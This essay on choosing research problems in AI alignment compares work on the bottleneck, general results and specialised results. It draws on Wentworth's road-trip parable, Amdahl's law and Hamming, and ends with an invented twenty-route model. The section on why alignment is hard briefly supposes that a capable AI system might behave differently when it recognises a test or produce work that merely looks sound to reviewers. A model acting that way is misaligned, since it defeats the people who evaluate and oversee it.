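# Bottleneck-focused and generalisable research in hard fields: the arguments, the costs and the evidence

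## What is the choice, and why does it arise in AI alignment?

Researchers in any field with a large unsolved problem have to decide which part of it to work on. They can work on the part that blocks progress on the rest, look for results that will be useful however the whole problem is eventually solved, or solve a specific smaller problem that may or may not be part of the solution. The choice is hardest when nobody yet knows what the solution looks like. Researchers now argue openly about it in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what people intend.

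Suppose three groups of researchers are studying a disease with no known cause. The first group looks for the cause. Doctors can do little except treat symptoms until someone finds it, so this group is working on the *bottleneck*, the part of a problem that must be solved before progress on other parts can achieve much. The second group develops a blood test that detects the disease early. Anyone who runs a trial of a treatment will want such a test, whatever the cause proves to be, so it is a *general result*, one that stays useful under most of the approaches that might succeed. The third group suspects a particular protein in the liver and works out how to deliver a drug to liver cells. Patients will need that delivery method if the protein is to blame, but not if the cause is a virus in the gut, so it is a *specialised result*, one that is useful only if one particular approach, or one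 of a few, succeeds.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose February 2025 post started the present argument, would support both the search for the cause and the blood test. He holds that a researcher should attack the bottleneck or, failing that, produce something general enough to fit whatever solution emerges there. The dispute is over work that does neither, like the liver delivery method. Wentworth expects most such work to prove useless, while his critics think it makes up most of the useful work in many fields.

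In this argument, a result's generality is the chance that it will be part of the final solution, given that somebody solves the whole problem. If there are five equally likely theories of the disease and the delivery method fits only the liver theory, its generality is about 20%. The blood test's might be close to 100%. Some of Wentworth's critics prefer to measure the chance that later work will use the result. A result can rate high on this measure and low on the first. For example, researchers might use the delivery method in the experiment that rules out the liver theory, so it would help their research without being part of the cure.

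### What a bottleneck is

Wentworth illustrates a bottleneck with a slow computer program that has three steps and takes 100 seconds to run. Some inexperienced programmers start with the first step, which loads a library of ready-made code, and make it ten times faster. The running time falls to 99.7 seconds. If they had timed the steps first, they might have found that the second takes 95 of the 100 seconds, so even reducing the other two to zero seconds would save only 5%.

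Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. It takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was concerned with how much anyone could gain by running one program on many processors at once. In its usual modern form the law is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

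where f is the share of the running time that goes to the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. For the programmers who perfect everything except the slow step, f is 0.05 and s grows without limit, so f/s vanishes and the speed-up is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Suppose they leave those steps alone and merely double the speed of the slow one. Now f is 0.95 and s is 2, and the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 1.9. The program finishes in 52.5 seconds. They don't even need to double it: cutting the slow step from 95 seconds to 90 already matches everything that they could possibly gain elsewhere.

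The law also limits what work at the bottleneck can achieve. In an example from Saylor Academy, an online education provider, 95% of a program's work can run on many processors at once and the remaining 5% cannot, so no number of processors will make the whole program more than 20 times faster. The bottleneck moves well before the program reaches that limit. If the programmers make their slow step 20 times faster, it takes 4.75 seconds, and the two steps that were not worth speeding up before now take more than half of the run. The bottleneck in a problem can therefore change over time, and advice to ignore the other parts holds only until it does.

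The arithmetic applies only partly to research. Programmers can time each step before they change anything, but nobody can time the steps of a cure that does not exist yet, so the advice is harder to follow in research. Wentworth's claim about research also goes further than Amdahl's law. Under Amdahl's law, work away from the bottleneck gains little, but the 0.3 seconds stay saved whatever happens to the slow step. He thinks that in research even this small gain usually disappears. The program would lose its 0.3-second gain in the same way if whoever rewrote the slow step switched to a different library, because nobody would then need the old one to load faster.

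How often that happens depends on how the problem divides. A *subproblem* is a part of a larger problem that someone can state and work on by itself. Subproblems are *separable* when people can combine their solutions without redoing one another's work. If a research problem's subproblems are separable, Amdahl's law describes them fairly well and small contributions add up, though slowly. If they are not, solving the central one changes what the others are, and earlier work on them may not *carry over*. Work carries over if it remains useful after the field's methods or technology change.

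### Why alignment is thought hard

A *paradigm* is the set of shared methods and assumptions within which a field works at a given time. In AI's current paradigm, developers train very large neural networks (programs with enormous numbers of adjustable values) on text and other data, then adjust them further until their behaviour gets good scores from people or automatic checks. Alignment research has no paradigm as settled as this. Some researchers try to improve the scoring. Others study the inner workings of trained networks to find out what they are computing, and others want a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems that would apply to machines of any design. These are a few of the approaches in the *solution space*, the set of all approaches that might solve the whole problem, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody knows how large that set is, and few people work on alignment.

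The lack of an agreed method matters more because alignment researchers also lack an agreed test of success. Researchers who disagree about how to cure a disease can find out who was right by seeing whether patients recover. Alignment researchers test existing systems, but they want to know about systems that do not exist yet and may be more capable than the people who check them. Good behaviour today is some evidence about those systems, but researchers dispute how much, because a more capable system might behave differently when it recognises a test, or produce work that looks sound to a reviewer who cannot judge it. A researcher who believes she has solved alignment for such systems therefore cannot demonstrate it in a way that all her colleagues would accept.

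AI alignment has no agreed method, so a researcher who solves a subproblem can't easily say which eventual solution it would fit into. It also has no agreed test, so it is hard to tell whether a proposed solution to the central problem works, and people can go on disagreeing about what the central problem is. Some researchers, however, think that careful and laborious use of present methods could remove much of the danger. If they are right, the range of solutions that matter is narrower than it looks, and specialised work within today's paradigm is a much better bet.

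### Older forms of the question

Scientists were advising each other on this choice long before alignment existed as a field. The best-known advice comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled that he used to join the chemists' table at lunch, where he asked what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were working at Bell Labs if their work was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important, and after that he had to find somewhere else to eat.

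Hamming considered a problem important only if "you have a reasonable attack", a condition people often leave out when they remember the story as advice to attack the biggest problem. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have earned anyone at Bell Labs a Nobel Prize, he said, but nobody there worked on them because nobody knew how to approach them. The great scientists he had known kept between ten and twenty large problems in mind until a new idea gave them a way to attack one, then dropped everything else to pursue it. Applied to alignment, this argument supports work on the bottleneck only for people who have some idea of how to approach it.

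Hamming also recommended something very close to aiming for general results. He had been using an early computer to solve other scientists' problems one at a time, and the prospect of doing this for the rest of his life depressed him. He resolved never again to solve an isolated problem except as an example of a class, and asked himself how to prepare for all of next year's problems without knowing what they would be. He also warned against the opposite error of neglecting small problems. In his view, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, could not follow it up because after such a success he could no longer bring himself to work on anything small. Hamming thought great scientists often stop doing the small work that grows into important results.

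All this is suggestive evidence at best. Hamming drew on biographies, questions he asked colleagues and his own career, and biographies are seldom written about people who spent twenty years on an important problem and failed. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him he had thought about the question all summer. McCall became head of his department soon afterwards, and Hamming never heard of the others at the table again. But McCall also said he had not changed his research.

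Peter Medawar, a British biologist and Nobel laureate, emphasised feasibility. In the essays collected in *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), he compared research with politics, the art of the possible. He wrote that scientists win no admiration for failing at problems beyond their competence, and that good scientists "study the most important problems they think they can solve". *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes the passage at length. Medawar concluded that some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on anyone's practical agenda. But he did not favour safe, minor work. A Chemistry World column, *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough*, quotes his insistence that scientists who want to make important discoveries must study important problems.

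Hamming and Medawar could both leave a problem alone until it became tractable. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought this freedom helped explain why natural scientists solve problems so quickly, since they need not take one up merely because it is urgent. Many alignment researchers chose their problem because they think it is urgent. If they are right, waiting for a problem to become tractable may be poor advice for solving alignment in time, even if it is good advice for a scientific career.

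The historian of technology Thomas Hughes gave the name *reverse salient* to a component that lags behind the rest of a technical system and holds all of it back. The image comes from warfare, according to the magazine strategy+business, where one section of an advancing army falls behind and stops the rest from accomplishing its mission. Hughes (1991) describes the case of the ship's compass in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. In the second half of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors and lights, which created magnetic fields that threw off the magnetic compass. As guns improved and their range grew, small errors in the compass reading also produced larger errors in aim. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on this one component, and by the eve of the First World War they had developed the gyrocompass,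 which relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism. Progress elsewhere had created this bottleneck, and nobody could have worked on it usefully before then.

A reverse salient differs slightly from a bottleneck. *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* (Dedehayir, 2009) points out that some component always limits a system, but nobody has to improve it while the system performs well enough. It becomes a reverse salient when people demand more of the system. In alignment, researchers who are content with keeping the next generation of systems under control may therefore see a different bottleneck from those who want a method that holds for any system.

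Dedehayir also retells, from Hughes, a case in which work on a bottleneck failed to remove it. Thomas Edison's direct-current system could not deliver electricity cheaply beyond a certain distance. Edison added a third wire, tried new arrangements of generators and used storage batteries. These helped somewhat, but it took a different system, alternating current, to solve the problem. Still, Edison's engineers had an advantage that alignment researchers lack, since they had a working network and could tell from its costs which part was failing.

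### One researcher's choice and the field's

Hamming told his audience that his talk was about how each of them did their own research, not about managing research. What one researcher should work on is a different question from how all researchers should be spread across problems, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to the other.

Suppose ten laboratories study the disease in the earlier example, and five are enough to settle either theory. On the evidence, the liver theory has a 50% chance of being right and the gut theory 30%, which leaves 20% for causes nobody has thought of. If every laboratory picks the most likely theory, all ten work on the liver, and the field has a 50% chance of finding the cause. If five move to the gut, the chance rises to 80%, even though those five are now working on a theory that is probably false. This gain depends on five laboratories being enough.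 If settling a theory took all ten, splitting them would settle neither. To work out the best arrangement, a laboratory has to know what the others are working on as well as how strong each theory is.

Risk is another reason to separate the two questions. A doctoral student may have good reason to refuse a project with a 70% chance of leading nowhere, because she has only one career. The field has many researchers, so it can benefit from such projects even if most of them fail, provided that the successes are large enough.

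Wentworth addresses the individual researcher with modest aims who hopes to add a little to a hard field. One reply is that, for the field as a whole, it may be reasonable for many people to work on subproblems that will mostly prove worthless, because nobody can tell beforehand which few will matter. Wentworth answers that people often can tell, at least roughly, and that generality is the main test he knows for doing so.

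## Why attack the central problem, or otherwise do only work that fits any solution?

Wentworth makes his case for generality with a parable. Seven friends in San Francisco, in the days before online maps, have to plan a drive to their hotel in Los Angeles. Alice takes on the central question of which main road to follow. She takes a while to settle on the I-5, an inland motorway, and in the meantime the other six try to help.

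The Subproblem Solver works out a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, two towns near the coast, because San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles. The Forward Chainer starts from the car park in San Francisco and looks for roads that lead south and a little east. The Backward Chainer starts from the hotel and looks for roads that lead north and a little west. The Clever One realises that they will need petrol and finds a station about halfway, in Paso Robles, also near the coast. Alice's choice of the I-5 makes all of this useless. The I-5 bypasses the stretch from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, the fastest way to reach the I-5 is to leave San Francisco heading east, and the friends would rather fill up on the I-5 than detour to the coast. The Backward Chainer comes close, since only a few routes look better than the I-5 by the north-and-west test, but Wentworth attributes this to luck.

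The other two do better. The Very General Helper buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The last friend, whom Wentworth calls The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit, realizes before she starts that Alice's answer will change everyone else's problem. She looks for a part of the journey that most answers would share, and notices that only a couple of easy passes lead through the mountains just north of Los Angeles, one for the I-5 and one for Route 1 on the coast. She plans a way to the hotel from each, so the end of the route is ready when Alice picks the I-5.

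Half of this friend's work went to waste too, since nobody needed the directions from Route 1. The waste was tolerable because there were only two passes. With twenty, she would have had to plan twenty endings to use one. Her method works when all the possible solutions, however many there are, go through the same few places.

The Backward Chainer's mistake was committing to one route, not starting from the destination. A commenter on the post rewrote the character as Becky, who phones the hotel, reserves a parking space and takes down directions from the three main approaches because she doesn't know which road Alice will choose. Becky also works backwards, but her work remains useful because it doesn't depend on a single route.

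### The argument step by step

Without the road trip, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The bottleneck is much harder to solve than the other subproblems.
2. Whoever solves it may therefore make the other subproblems harder, or spoil existing solutions to them, because finding new solutions to those costs less than finding a second solution to the bottleneck.
3. Someone who solves another subproblem has no such freedom. Nobody will give up a solution to the bottleneck to rescue a cheaper piece of work, so the cheaper piece has to fit.
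4. Nobody knows yet what the solution to the bottleneck will be. There are many possibilities, and the other subproblems look very different under each of them.
5. A result that fits only one or a few of those possibilities will therefore probably fit the wrong ones, and people will discard it.

Suppose Alice spent ten hours finding her road and the Clever One spent half an hour finding the petrol station. If the station isn't on Alice's road, the friends can spend another half hour looking for a new station, or they can ask Alice for a new road, which might take her another ten hours. They will always discard the Clever One's answer, because her problem is easier to solve again.

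Wentworth therefore warns that a contribution without this generality "will not be small; it will be completely worthless". He adds that, in this one respect, a researcher with modest aims has a harder task than one attacking the central problem. People often choose a modest contribution to avoid worrying about the central problem, but to make one that lasts they have to know enough about that problem to say what its possible solutions have in common.

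The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Wentworth supports it in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), an account of his own research programme, where he argues that the problem itself determines which ways of dividing it will work, and that people who choose a division without studying the problem usually choose a bad one. He retells a conversation about an imaginary organisation with one team that piles up rocks and another that tests widgets. The teams agree that they need to consult each other only about office space. The widget team then proposes to pay someone to take all the rocks away, and to install a testing machine that will shake the whole building. Neither plan affects office space, so the manager approves both. The Subproblem Solver made the same kind of mistake by assuming that the road from Monterey to San Luis Obispo was a section of the journey because it was a natural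 section of the map.

The second premise is open to a practical objection. MacIver's *The hard problem with hard problems* argues that people who take on something hard concentrate on the hard part, because they expect to fail there, and so neglect basic housekeeping. Someone who tries to make a soufflé out of cabbage will fail because of the cabbage, not because soufflés are hard. Wentworth can answer that the friends should buy petrol, but only after Alice has chosen the road. That answer assumes there will be time. If they have to leave as soon as she decides, they may not have the half hour it takes to find petrol, even though that is short compared with her ten hours. Similarly, researchers in a field with a deadline need to know how much time the easier subproblems will take, as well as how much effort, before they put them off.

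### Two ways to help without solving the bottleneck

Wentworth leaves two strategies open to people who are not attacking the bottleneck. They can supply something useful on any route, as the Very General Helper did, or look for a subproblem that most routes share, as the friend with the mountain passes did.

Better tools may be the closest thing in research to work that fits any solution. One commenter points out that improvements in measurement, such as the microscope in medicine, tend to stay useful and spread in unexpected ways. Statistical analysis by computer is another example, since it finds patterns that nobody could have found by hand in 1920. But this strategy can become crowded, so that more work of the same kind adds very little. Another commenter worries that researchers who all aim at generality would mostly end up as "Very General Helpers".

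Wentworth says more about the other strategy in an earlier essay, *Plans are predictions not optimization targets*, where he uses the term *robust bottleneck* for a subproblem that stands in the way of many different plans. He contrasts a teenager who wants to become a doctor, and can plan on college, medical school and residency, with somebody in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials, the device that became the transistor. In 1940 nobody knew the steps, and the first concrete plans had failed. Wentworth would have started by making sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and by finding ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Whenever a result looked odd, he would have worked out which conditions he had to control to reproduce it. He thinks such work would have helped under many theories of how an amplifier might function.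 It might also have drawn attention to two things that proved crucial: very pure silicon with small amounts of other elements added, and the surfaces where different materials meet.

Wentworth chose these strategies knowing how the story ended, so the example illustrates his method better than it shows that the method works. He also infers that a subproblem found in many known plans probably appears in plans nobody has thought of, including the one that will succeed. This treats the known plans as a sample of all plans, which is reasonable if they differ widely but not if the same few people devised them all from the same assumptions. The friend with the map in the parable had better evidence and didn't need this inference, because the mountains limit every route, including those nobody has thought of.

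Wentworth has chosen to focus his own research on what he calls *natural abstraction*, the question of which features of the world a wide variety of learning systems, including people and AI systems, would all come to use as concepts. *The Plan − 2023 Version* argues that very different approaches to alignment face this question. A researcher who wants to read an AI system's goals from its inner workings has to know which parts of the network stand for concepts and how to translate those into human ones. A researcher who wants to define mathematically a thing that copies itself, such as a bacterium, has to say what counts as a copy, which Wentworth thinks is about 80% of the job.

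He also reports one small test. He originally planned to give AI systems human values as their goal. He later thought that *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, was probably a better goal, but his research agenda hardly changed, because both plans needed an account of abstraction. He would expect this if he had found a robust bottleneck. However, he was judging his own agenda, and the two plans are closely related.

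In *The plan 2025 update* (2025), Wentworth is still working mainly on natural abstraction and describes himself as looking for the next foothold. One commenter objects that he studies a few examples and then jumps to the most general kind of theory, a habit that Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle. Another compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. If they are right, a subproblem that every route shares can be as hard as the central problem, so choosing to work on it is not necessarily the more modest option.

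Both strategies assume that a contribution has to end up in the final solution. A later comment on the parable adds two characters who don't fit this assumption. The Time Buyer finds measures that wouldn't handle the hardest version of the problem but would delay disaster until Alice has finished. The Trip Canceler persuades everyone to stay at home, or at least to leave later. Neither contributes to the route, but in alignment both might matter a great deal.

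### What a small gain costs

The parable is meant to show that work away from the bottleneck usually loses its value. In a 2018 essay, Wentworth had already argued that people should avoid such work even when it keeps its value. He called the mistake the *epsilon fallacy*, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

The example of the slow program that gained only 0.3 seconds comes from this essay. The programmers might say that the change is still an improvement, that enough such improvements will add up, or that even a small percentage matters when a program is this slow. Wentworth accepts that these claims can be true, but argues that the programmers should compare the gain with what the same effort would have achieved at the bottleneck, not with doing nothing. Even if the change took only two minutes, they would probably have done better to spend that time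 finding the slow step.

This argument needs fewer premises than the parable. It requires only that something better was available, whether or not the small gain survives. Wentworth thinks something better is usually available, because he believes most real problems resemble the slow program. But his main example, American carbon emissions, is disputed.

A critic who works on alignment replied that people trying to make a total smaller should work on whichever part shrinks fastest for a given effort, which need not be the largest part. Suppose a day's work on the first step is certain to save 0.3 seconds, while a day's work on the slow step will either halve its 95 seconds, saving 47.5, or achieve nothing. The slow step is the better choice if the chance of success is above 0.3/47.5, or about 0.6%. Most programmers would accept those odds, but if many able people have already failed at a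 field's central problem, one more person's chance of solving it in a given year could easily be lower than 0.6%. The comparison then depends on whether the researcher meets Hamming's condition of having a reasonable attack on the problem.

The argument also assumes that people can move their effort to the bottleneck. Another critic pointed out that experts in semiconductor physics would not be much use in drilling for gas. Wentworth suspects that people should give their existing skills almost no weight, because they seldom acquired them with the problem in mind, and he thinks people stick to them mostly because they don't want to abandon past effort. This seems too strong. The physicist can't recover her years of training whatever she does next, but she can still do more in a week on semiconductors than in a week on drilling, and that difference is relevant to which she should choose. Drilling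 may well still be the better choice if it matters far more, or if she has thirty years left to learn it.

*The mature optimization handbook*, Facebook's guide for programmers, recommends speeding up code mainly in mature systems whose overall design has settled. New code is almost always slow, according to the handbook, but it is also likely to be thrown away as the program develops. An improvement is worth making only if it lasts long enough for its benefits to outweigh both the time spent on it and the value of whatever else the programmer could have done.

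### Betting on a likely route

A commenter called Ruby objected that help doesn't have to fit every route to be worthwhile. Suppose the main candidates are the I-5 and an invented J-6, with some chance of an unexpected route. One helper is already buying snacks, and another is working on the parts that most routes share. A third could reasonably estimate a 65% chance that Alice will choose the I-5, and plan on that basis. Ruby added that this helper should keep track of the bet, and perhaps switch if the odds change.

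Some invented numbers show when she is right to do this. Suppose a detailed plan for the I-5 would save the friends an hour if they take that road and nothing if they don't, while another general contribution would certainly save 30 minutes. If there is a 65% chance that they take the I-5, the detailed plan saves 39 minutes on average, and it is the better choice as long as that chance is above 50%. If other people have already made the best general contributions, and one more would save only ten minutes, the detailed plan is better as long as the chance is above about 17%.

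Wentworth agreed that someone who really knows enough to put 65% on one route is fine. He said the challenging case is when nobody has any idea what the options are and the range of possibilities is huge.

This concession matters more than it may seem, because a plan that is probably worthless can still have value on average. If there are twenty equally likely roads and the detailed plan suits one of them, it has a 95% chance of saving nothing. But it still saves three minutes on average, so it would be worth making if that took one minute. Premises 1 to 5 support only the claim that specialised work will probably be worthless. To conclude that nobody should do it, Wentworth also has to show that its successes are too rare or too small to make up for the failures. Another commenter makes the same distinction, and says that refusing to do any specialised work would be like playing a game using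 only moves that are good whatever the opponent does.

A disagreement about strategy is therefore often a disagreement about odds. An alignment researcher who gives today's methods a 50% chance of being enough is in Ruby's position, and Wentworth admits that such a researcher may specialise in them. But Wentworth thinks 50% is far too high. The parable can't settle this, because the reader simply learns which road Alice chose.

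### Solving a narrower problem

Another commenter thinks that aiming to be too general is a main reason people fail to make progress. When computer scientists face a problem that is too hard to solve in general, they often assume it has some extra structure. The solution will be useless wherever that assumption is wrong, but at least they get one.

A hiker has 50 objects, each with a weight and a value, and wants the most valuable selection that her rucksack can hold. There are 2<sup>50</sup> possible selections, or about a million billion. This problem is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that a fast method for solving every case of it would give fast methods for a vast family of other problems. Nobody has found such a method. But if every weight is a multiple of 100 grams and the rucksack holds 20 kilograms, the hiker can fill in a table that gives, for the first object, the first two objects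 and so on, the best value she could carry at each of the 200 possible weight limits. For each entry, she compares leaving the newest object behind with taking it and filling the remaining weight as well as possible, which she can look up in the previous row. The table has 50 × 200 = 10,000 entries, so a computer fills it in almost at once. The method depends on the assumption about weights, and it stops being practical if they can be arbitrary numbers with many decimal places.

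Evan Chen, who coaches students for mathematical olympiads, gives similar advice to people who ask him for general rules about NP-hard questions. He tells them that they can learn rules of thumb that sometimes work and answers for specific cases, and that they would do better to ask how to solve a particular competition problem. *NP hard does not mean easy* gives the example of package managers, programs that choose compatible versions of all the components another program needs. This task is NP-hard, and their developers found existing general-purpose solvers too slow. The makers of one modern tool, PubGrub, therefore rewrote the solving method from scratch to add shortcuts based on knowledge about packages.

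In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner recommends a related move to people in his field, making a problem easier by dropping requirements. He notes that getting to the supermarket is easier than computing the fastest route there, which is easier than computing the fastest route for someone who has to run backwards and stop for jumping jacks. The hiker instead makes her problem easier by adding assumptions about the objects, but both solve less than the original problem.

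These examples count against Wentworth less than they seem to, because "general" has two meanings. The hiker's method is general if it can solve many *versions of her problem*, whereas Wentworth cares about how many *solutions to the rest of the problem* a result would fit. PubGrub's shortcuts are useless outside package management, but a programmer can rely on them whatever else the program does. Wentworth's demand for generality also applies only to people who are not working on the bottleneck, so Alice didn't need a method for planning every journey and could assume whatever helped her reach Los Angeles.

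The objection does succeed against a researcher who keeps looking for a result that fits everything when no such result is within reach. A narrower result may be the only kind she can get, and whether she should settle for it depends on whether she can check the assumption that makes it possible. The hiker can check hers by weighing her objects, but an alignment researcher who assumes that future AI systems will work much like present ones can't check that yet, so she has to estimate the odds, as Ruby did.

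### What the conclusion depends on

Wentworth's advice follows if a field has one dominant bottleneck, its solution would change most of the other subproblems, and nobody knows what that solution is likely to be.

If a field has no dominant bottleneck, no single answer like Alice's determines whether everyone else's work is useful. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks many fields have no such bottleneck and consist mostly of small components that people can improve separately.

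The second assumption, dependence, can hold for some subproblems and fail for others, as the snacks example shows. Where it fails, small contributions keep their value, and only the argument from opportunity cost counts against them. In alignment, Nate Soares, a researcher who shares much of Wentworth's pessimism, expects dependence to hold very widely. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system rapidly becomes capable across many fields, the methods used to align it fail to keep up, and many of its existing alignment properties break. If so, much of today's work on making AI systems behave well is like the petrol station in Paso Robles. But Soares is forecasting the behaviour of systems more capable than any he could study, and people who expect a smoother path have no reason to accept his forecast.

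The assumption of ignorance is the most delicate, because the argument needs researchers to know something about the possible routes but not which ones are likely. If they know the likely routes, they can bet on one, as Wentworth concedes. Researchers who know nothing about the routes can't tell what the routes share, so they can't recognise a general result. The friend who planned from the mountain passes had the required partial knowledge, since she had a map but did not know which road Alice would choose.

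## Do few researchers and many possible solutions favour general results?

Research that helps only if one particular solution is adopted is easier to justify when other researchers are already doing work that would help under any solution, and harder to justify as the number of possible solutions grows. In a comment on Wentworth's *So you want to make marginal progress* (2025), javanotmocha argued that general solutions are especially important in fields like alignment, which have few researchers and a large solution space.

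Javanotmocha was answering a critic who thought a field gains from many weakly general results, even if only a few prove useful. The critic compared insisting on general results to founding only companies that solve the typical person's problem. The critic accepted the point about the number of researchers, but asked why anyone should think alignment had a larger solution space than cancer research, javanotmocha's contrasting example.

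### How general is general enough?

The critic could think of nothing harder in biology than cancer. In most biological problems the genome sets fixed rules, but in cancer the genome itself changes as the disease evolves inside the patient. Javanotmocha withdrew the comparison, explaining that it came from sorting cancer treatments into three groups: immunotherapies, which turn the body's defences against the tumour; treatments aimed at stem cells or at the chemical marks that switch genes on and off; and "other". "Other" can hold any number of ideas, so having only three groups doesn't make the solution space small, and javanotmocha now thought the best solution was probably in that last group.

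Anyone could make alignment seem to have few routes in the same way, by sorting its approaches into better scoring, the study of trained networks, and "other". The number of routes depends on how finely someone divides them, so a count means little by itself. The two commenters went on to argue about a more useful question, which is how likely a particular result is to fit whatever succeeds.

Javanotmocha measured a result's generality by its chance of being in the final solution, as Wentworth's argument requires. They put the line between weakly and strongly general results at around 15–30%. The critic asked why there should be a line at all if more generality is simply better. Javanotmocha agreed that nothing special happens at 15% or 30%, and had given the figures only to check whether the two of them meant the same thing by "weak" and "strong".

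The critic preferred to judge a result by how likely later work is to use it, partly because they suspected that people recognise central problems only in retrospect. They also saw value in improvements that don't last. In rich countries, for example, people with HIV can live with the infection although nobody has a general cure. A researcher can also predict much more accurately whether colleagues working on nearby problems will use her result than whether it will fit a solution nobody has seen. The critic admitted one weakness in this measure, which is that a group of researchers can use one another's results for years without anybody outside the group needing them.

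The critic thought a person's time was justified by a 20% chance of success on their own measure, or by a 1% chance of the result being part of the final solution, which was javanotmocha's measure. These figures are compatible, since researchers use many results that never end up in a final solution. But 1% is a very low bar. If a hundred people each produce a result with an independent 1% chance of being in the solution, there is a 37% chance that none of the results is in it. Whether that is a good use of a hundred people depends on what else they could have done.

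Some history favours the critic's measure. *Productive mistakes not perfect answers*, from Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, points out that Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted observations less well than the system it replaced. Chemists worked out basic molecular formulas by combining several approaches, each of which got only part of the answer. Results like these were valuable because of what other people built on them. But the examples are all ideas that eventually led somewhere, and nobody keeps a list of the unpromising ideas that led nowhere.

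Wentworth doubts that the two measures differ very often. The commenter Kaj Sotala told him that, when he had a hypothesis, earlier work on topics that had looked insignificant often turned out to be useful. Wentworth replied that the results that prove unexpectedly useful are, predictably, the general ones. Another commenter asked, ironically, whether it had looked general to notice that bacteria weren't growing next to some mould in a dish, or that photographic film had fogged with no light near it. Those observations led to penicillin and to the discovery of radioactivity. Both proved very general, so Wentworth is right about them in hindsight, but a researcher choosing a project needs to know in advance which results will be general.

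Javanotmocha also proposed that a narrow result one-fifth as general as a broad one is the better choice only if it is more than five times as good on tractability and usefulness multiplied together. Tractability means how easy the result is to find and solve, and usefulness means how much it helps if it fits. For example, if a broad result has a 50% chance of fitting and takes six months, while a narrow one has a 10% chance, takes two months and would help twice as much, the narrow result is three times as tractable and twice as useful. Its combined advantage is six, which is more than five, so it is the better choice. Javanotmocha expected most narrow results to fail this test, and aimed most of their own search at general ones. Neither side offered data on how often narrow results pass it.

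The test also shows why generality can't be the only criterion. Another commenter distinguished an obscure project with no account of how it would help from one that will probably be irrelevant in 18 months but would change everything if it worked. Neither project is general, but the second can still have a good expected value. Javanotmocha didn't dismiss the second kind either, and gave a 35% chance that researchers would find a partly robust solution good enough to keep AI from killing everyone. One candidate they mentioned was self-other overlap, which trains an AI system to represent itself and others in similar ways, but they doubted that the effect would survive once a system could reflect on its own goals.

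### An example with twenty routes

An invented example shows how the number of researchers and the number of routes affect the choice between general and specialised work. A field has twenty possible routes to a solution, each equally likely to be right. A specialised result is worth 10 if its route is right and 0 otherwise. The first general result is worth 2 whichever route is right, and a second adds nothing. The values of general and specialised results add together.

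If there is only one researcher, she should produce the general result, which is certain to be worth 2, whereas a specialised result is worth 10/20, or 0.5, on average. A second researcher who arrives later should specialise, because producing the general result again would be worth nothing.

Specialists who choose their routes at random will sometimes choose the same one. Each has a 95% chance of missing the right route, so N of them all miss it with probability 0.95<sup>N</sup>, and their combined value is

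10 × (1 − 0.95<sup>N</sup>).

The table compares four ways in which the field might divide its researchers.

| Researchers | All pursue the general result | All specialise, at random | One general, the rest specialise at random | One general, the rest on different routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 6.42 | 8.23 | 11.50 |

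The general result is worth slightly more than the work of four specialists and slightly less than the work of five. But a field of four, five or two thousand researchers does much better if one person produces the general result and everyone else specialises than if they all aim for the general result or all specialise.

The number of researchers therefore matters only because general results run out. If every new general result added another 2 units of value, everybody should do general work, because twenty researchers could produce 40 units that way, while any number of specialists could produce at most 10 in total. If the second general result is worth 1 and the third 0.4, the first two researchers should do general work and the third should specialise. "Few researchers" therefore means few compared with the number of good general results not yet produced. A field of fifty people is short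 of researchers in this sense if it has a hundred useful tools to build, even though a field of five with only one such tool is not.

The number of routes matters differently, because it sets the odds that any one route is right. With a hundred routes, a specialised result is worth only 0.1 on average, so even a minor general result worth 0.4 is a better choice. With four routes, a specialised result is worth 2.5, and a lone researcher should choose it over the general one. But these values hold only if the routes are equally likely to be right. If one of the twenty has a 40% chance, a specialised result for that route is worth 4. A specialised result can therefore be the better choice even in an enormous solution space, if one route is a clear favourite.

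Javanotmocha's claim is therefore right if the probability is spread thinly over the routes and good general results have yet to be produced. Both conditions may well hold when a few researchers face a large solution space, but a small number of researchers doesn't guarantee them. The argument also gets weaker with each general result completed.

Researchers in the example also gain by coordinating. Twenty specialists who choose at random cover about thirteen routes on average. If they agree to take different routes, they cover all twenty, and their combined value rises from 6.42 to 10. Five specialists gain much less, from 2.26 to 2.50, because they are less likely to choose the same route. The critic worried about researchers unknowingly doing the same work and suggested that each could avoid this without coordinating by choosing a niche problem, but noted that niche problems seem less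 likely to generalise. This makes no difference in the example, where all the specialised results are equally narrow, but it might in a real field.

The most questionable number in the example is the 0 for a specialised result on the wrong route. Another commenter imagined friends who have not yet chosen a destination but could still learn how to choose a hotel by practising on random cities, even if they never use the hotels they pick. If a specialised result is worth about 1.6 to later work even when its route fails, its expected value reaches 2, the same as that of the general result. The critic counts this leftover value and javanotmocha doesn't, so they can agree on the odds of every route and still disagree about what to do.

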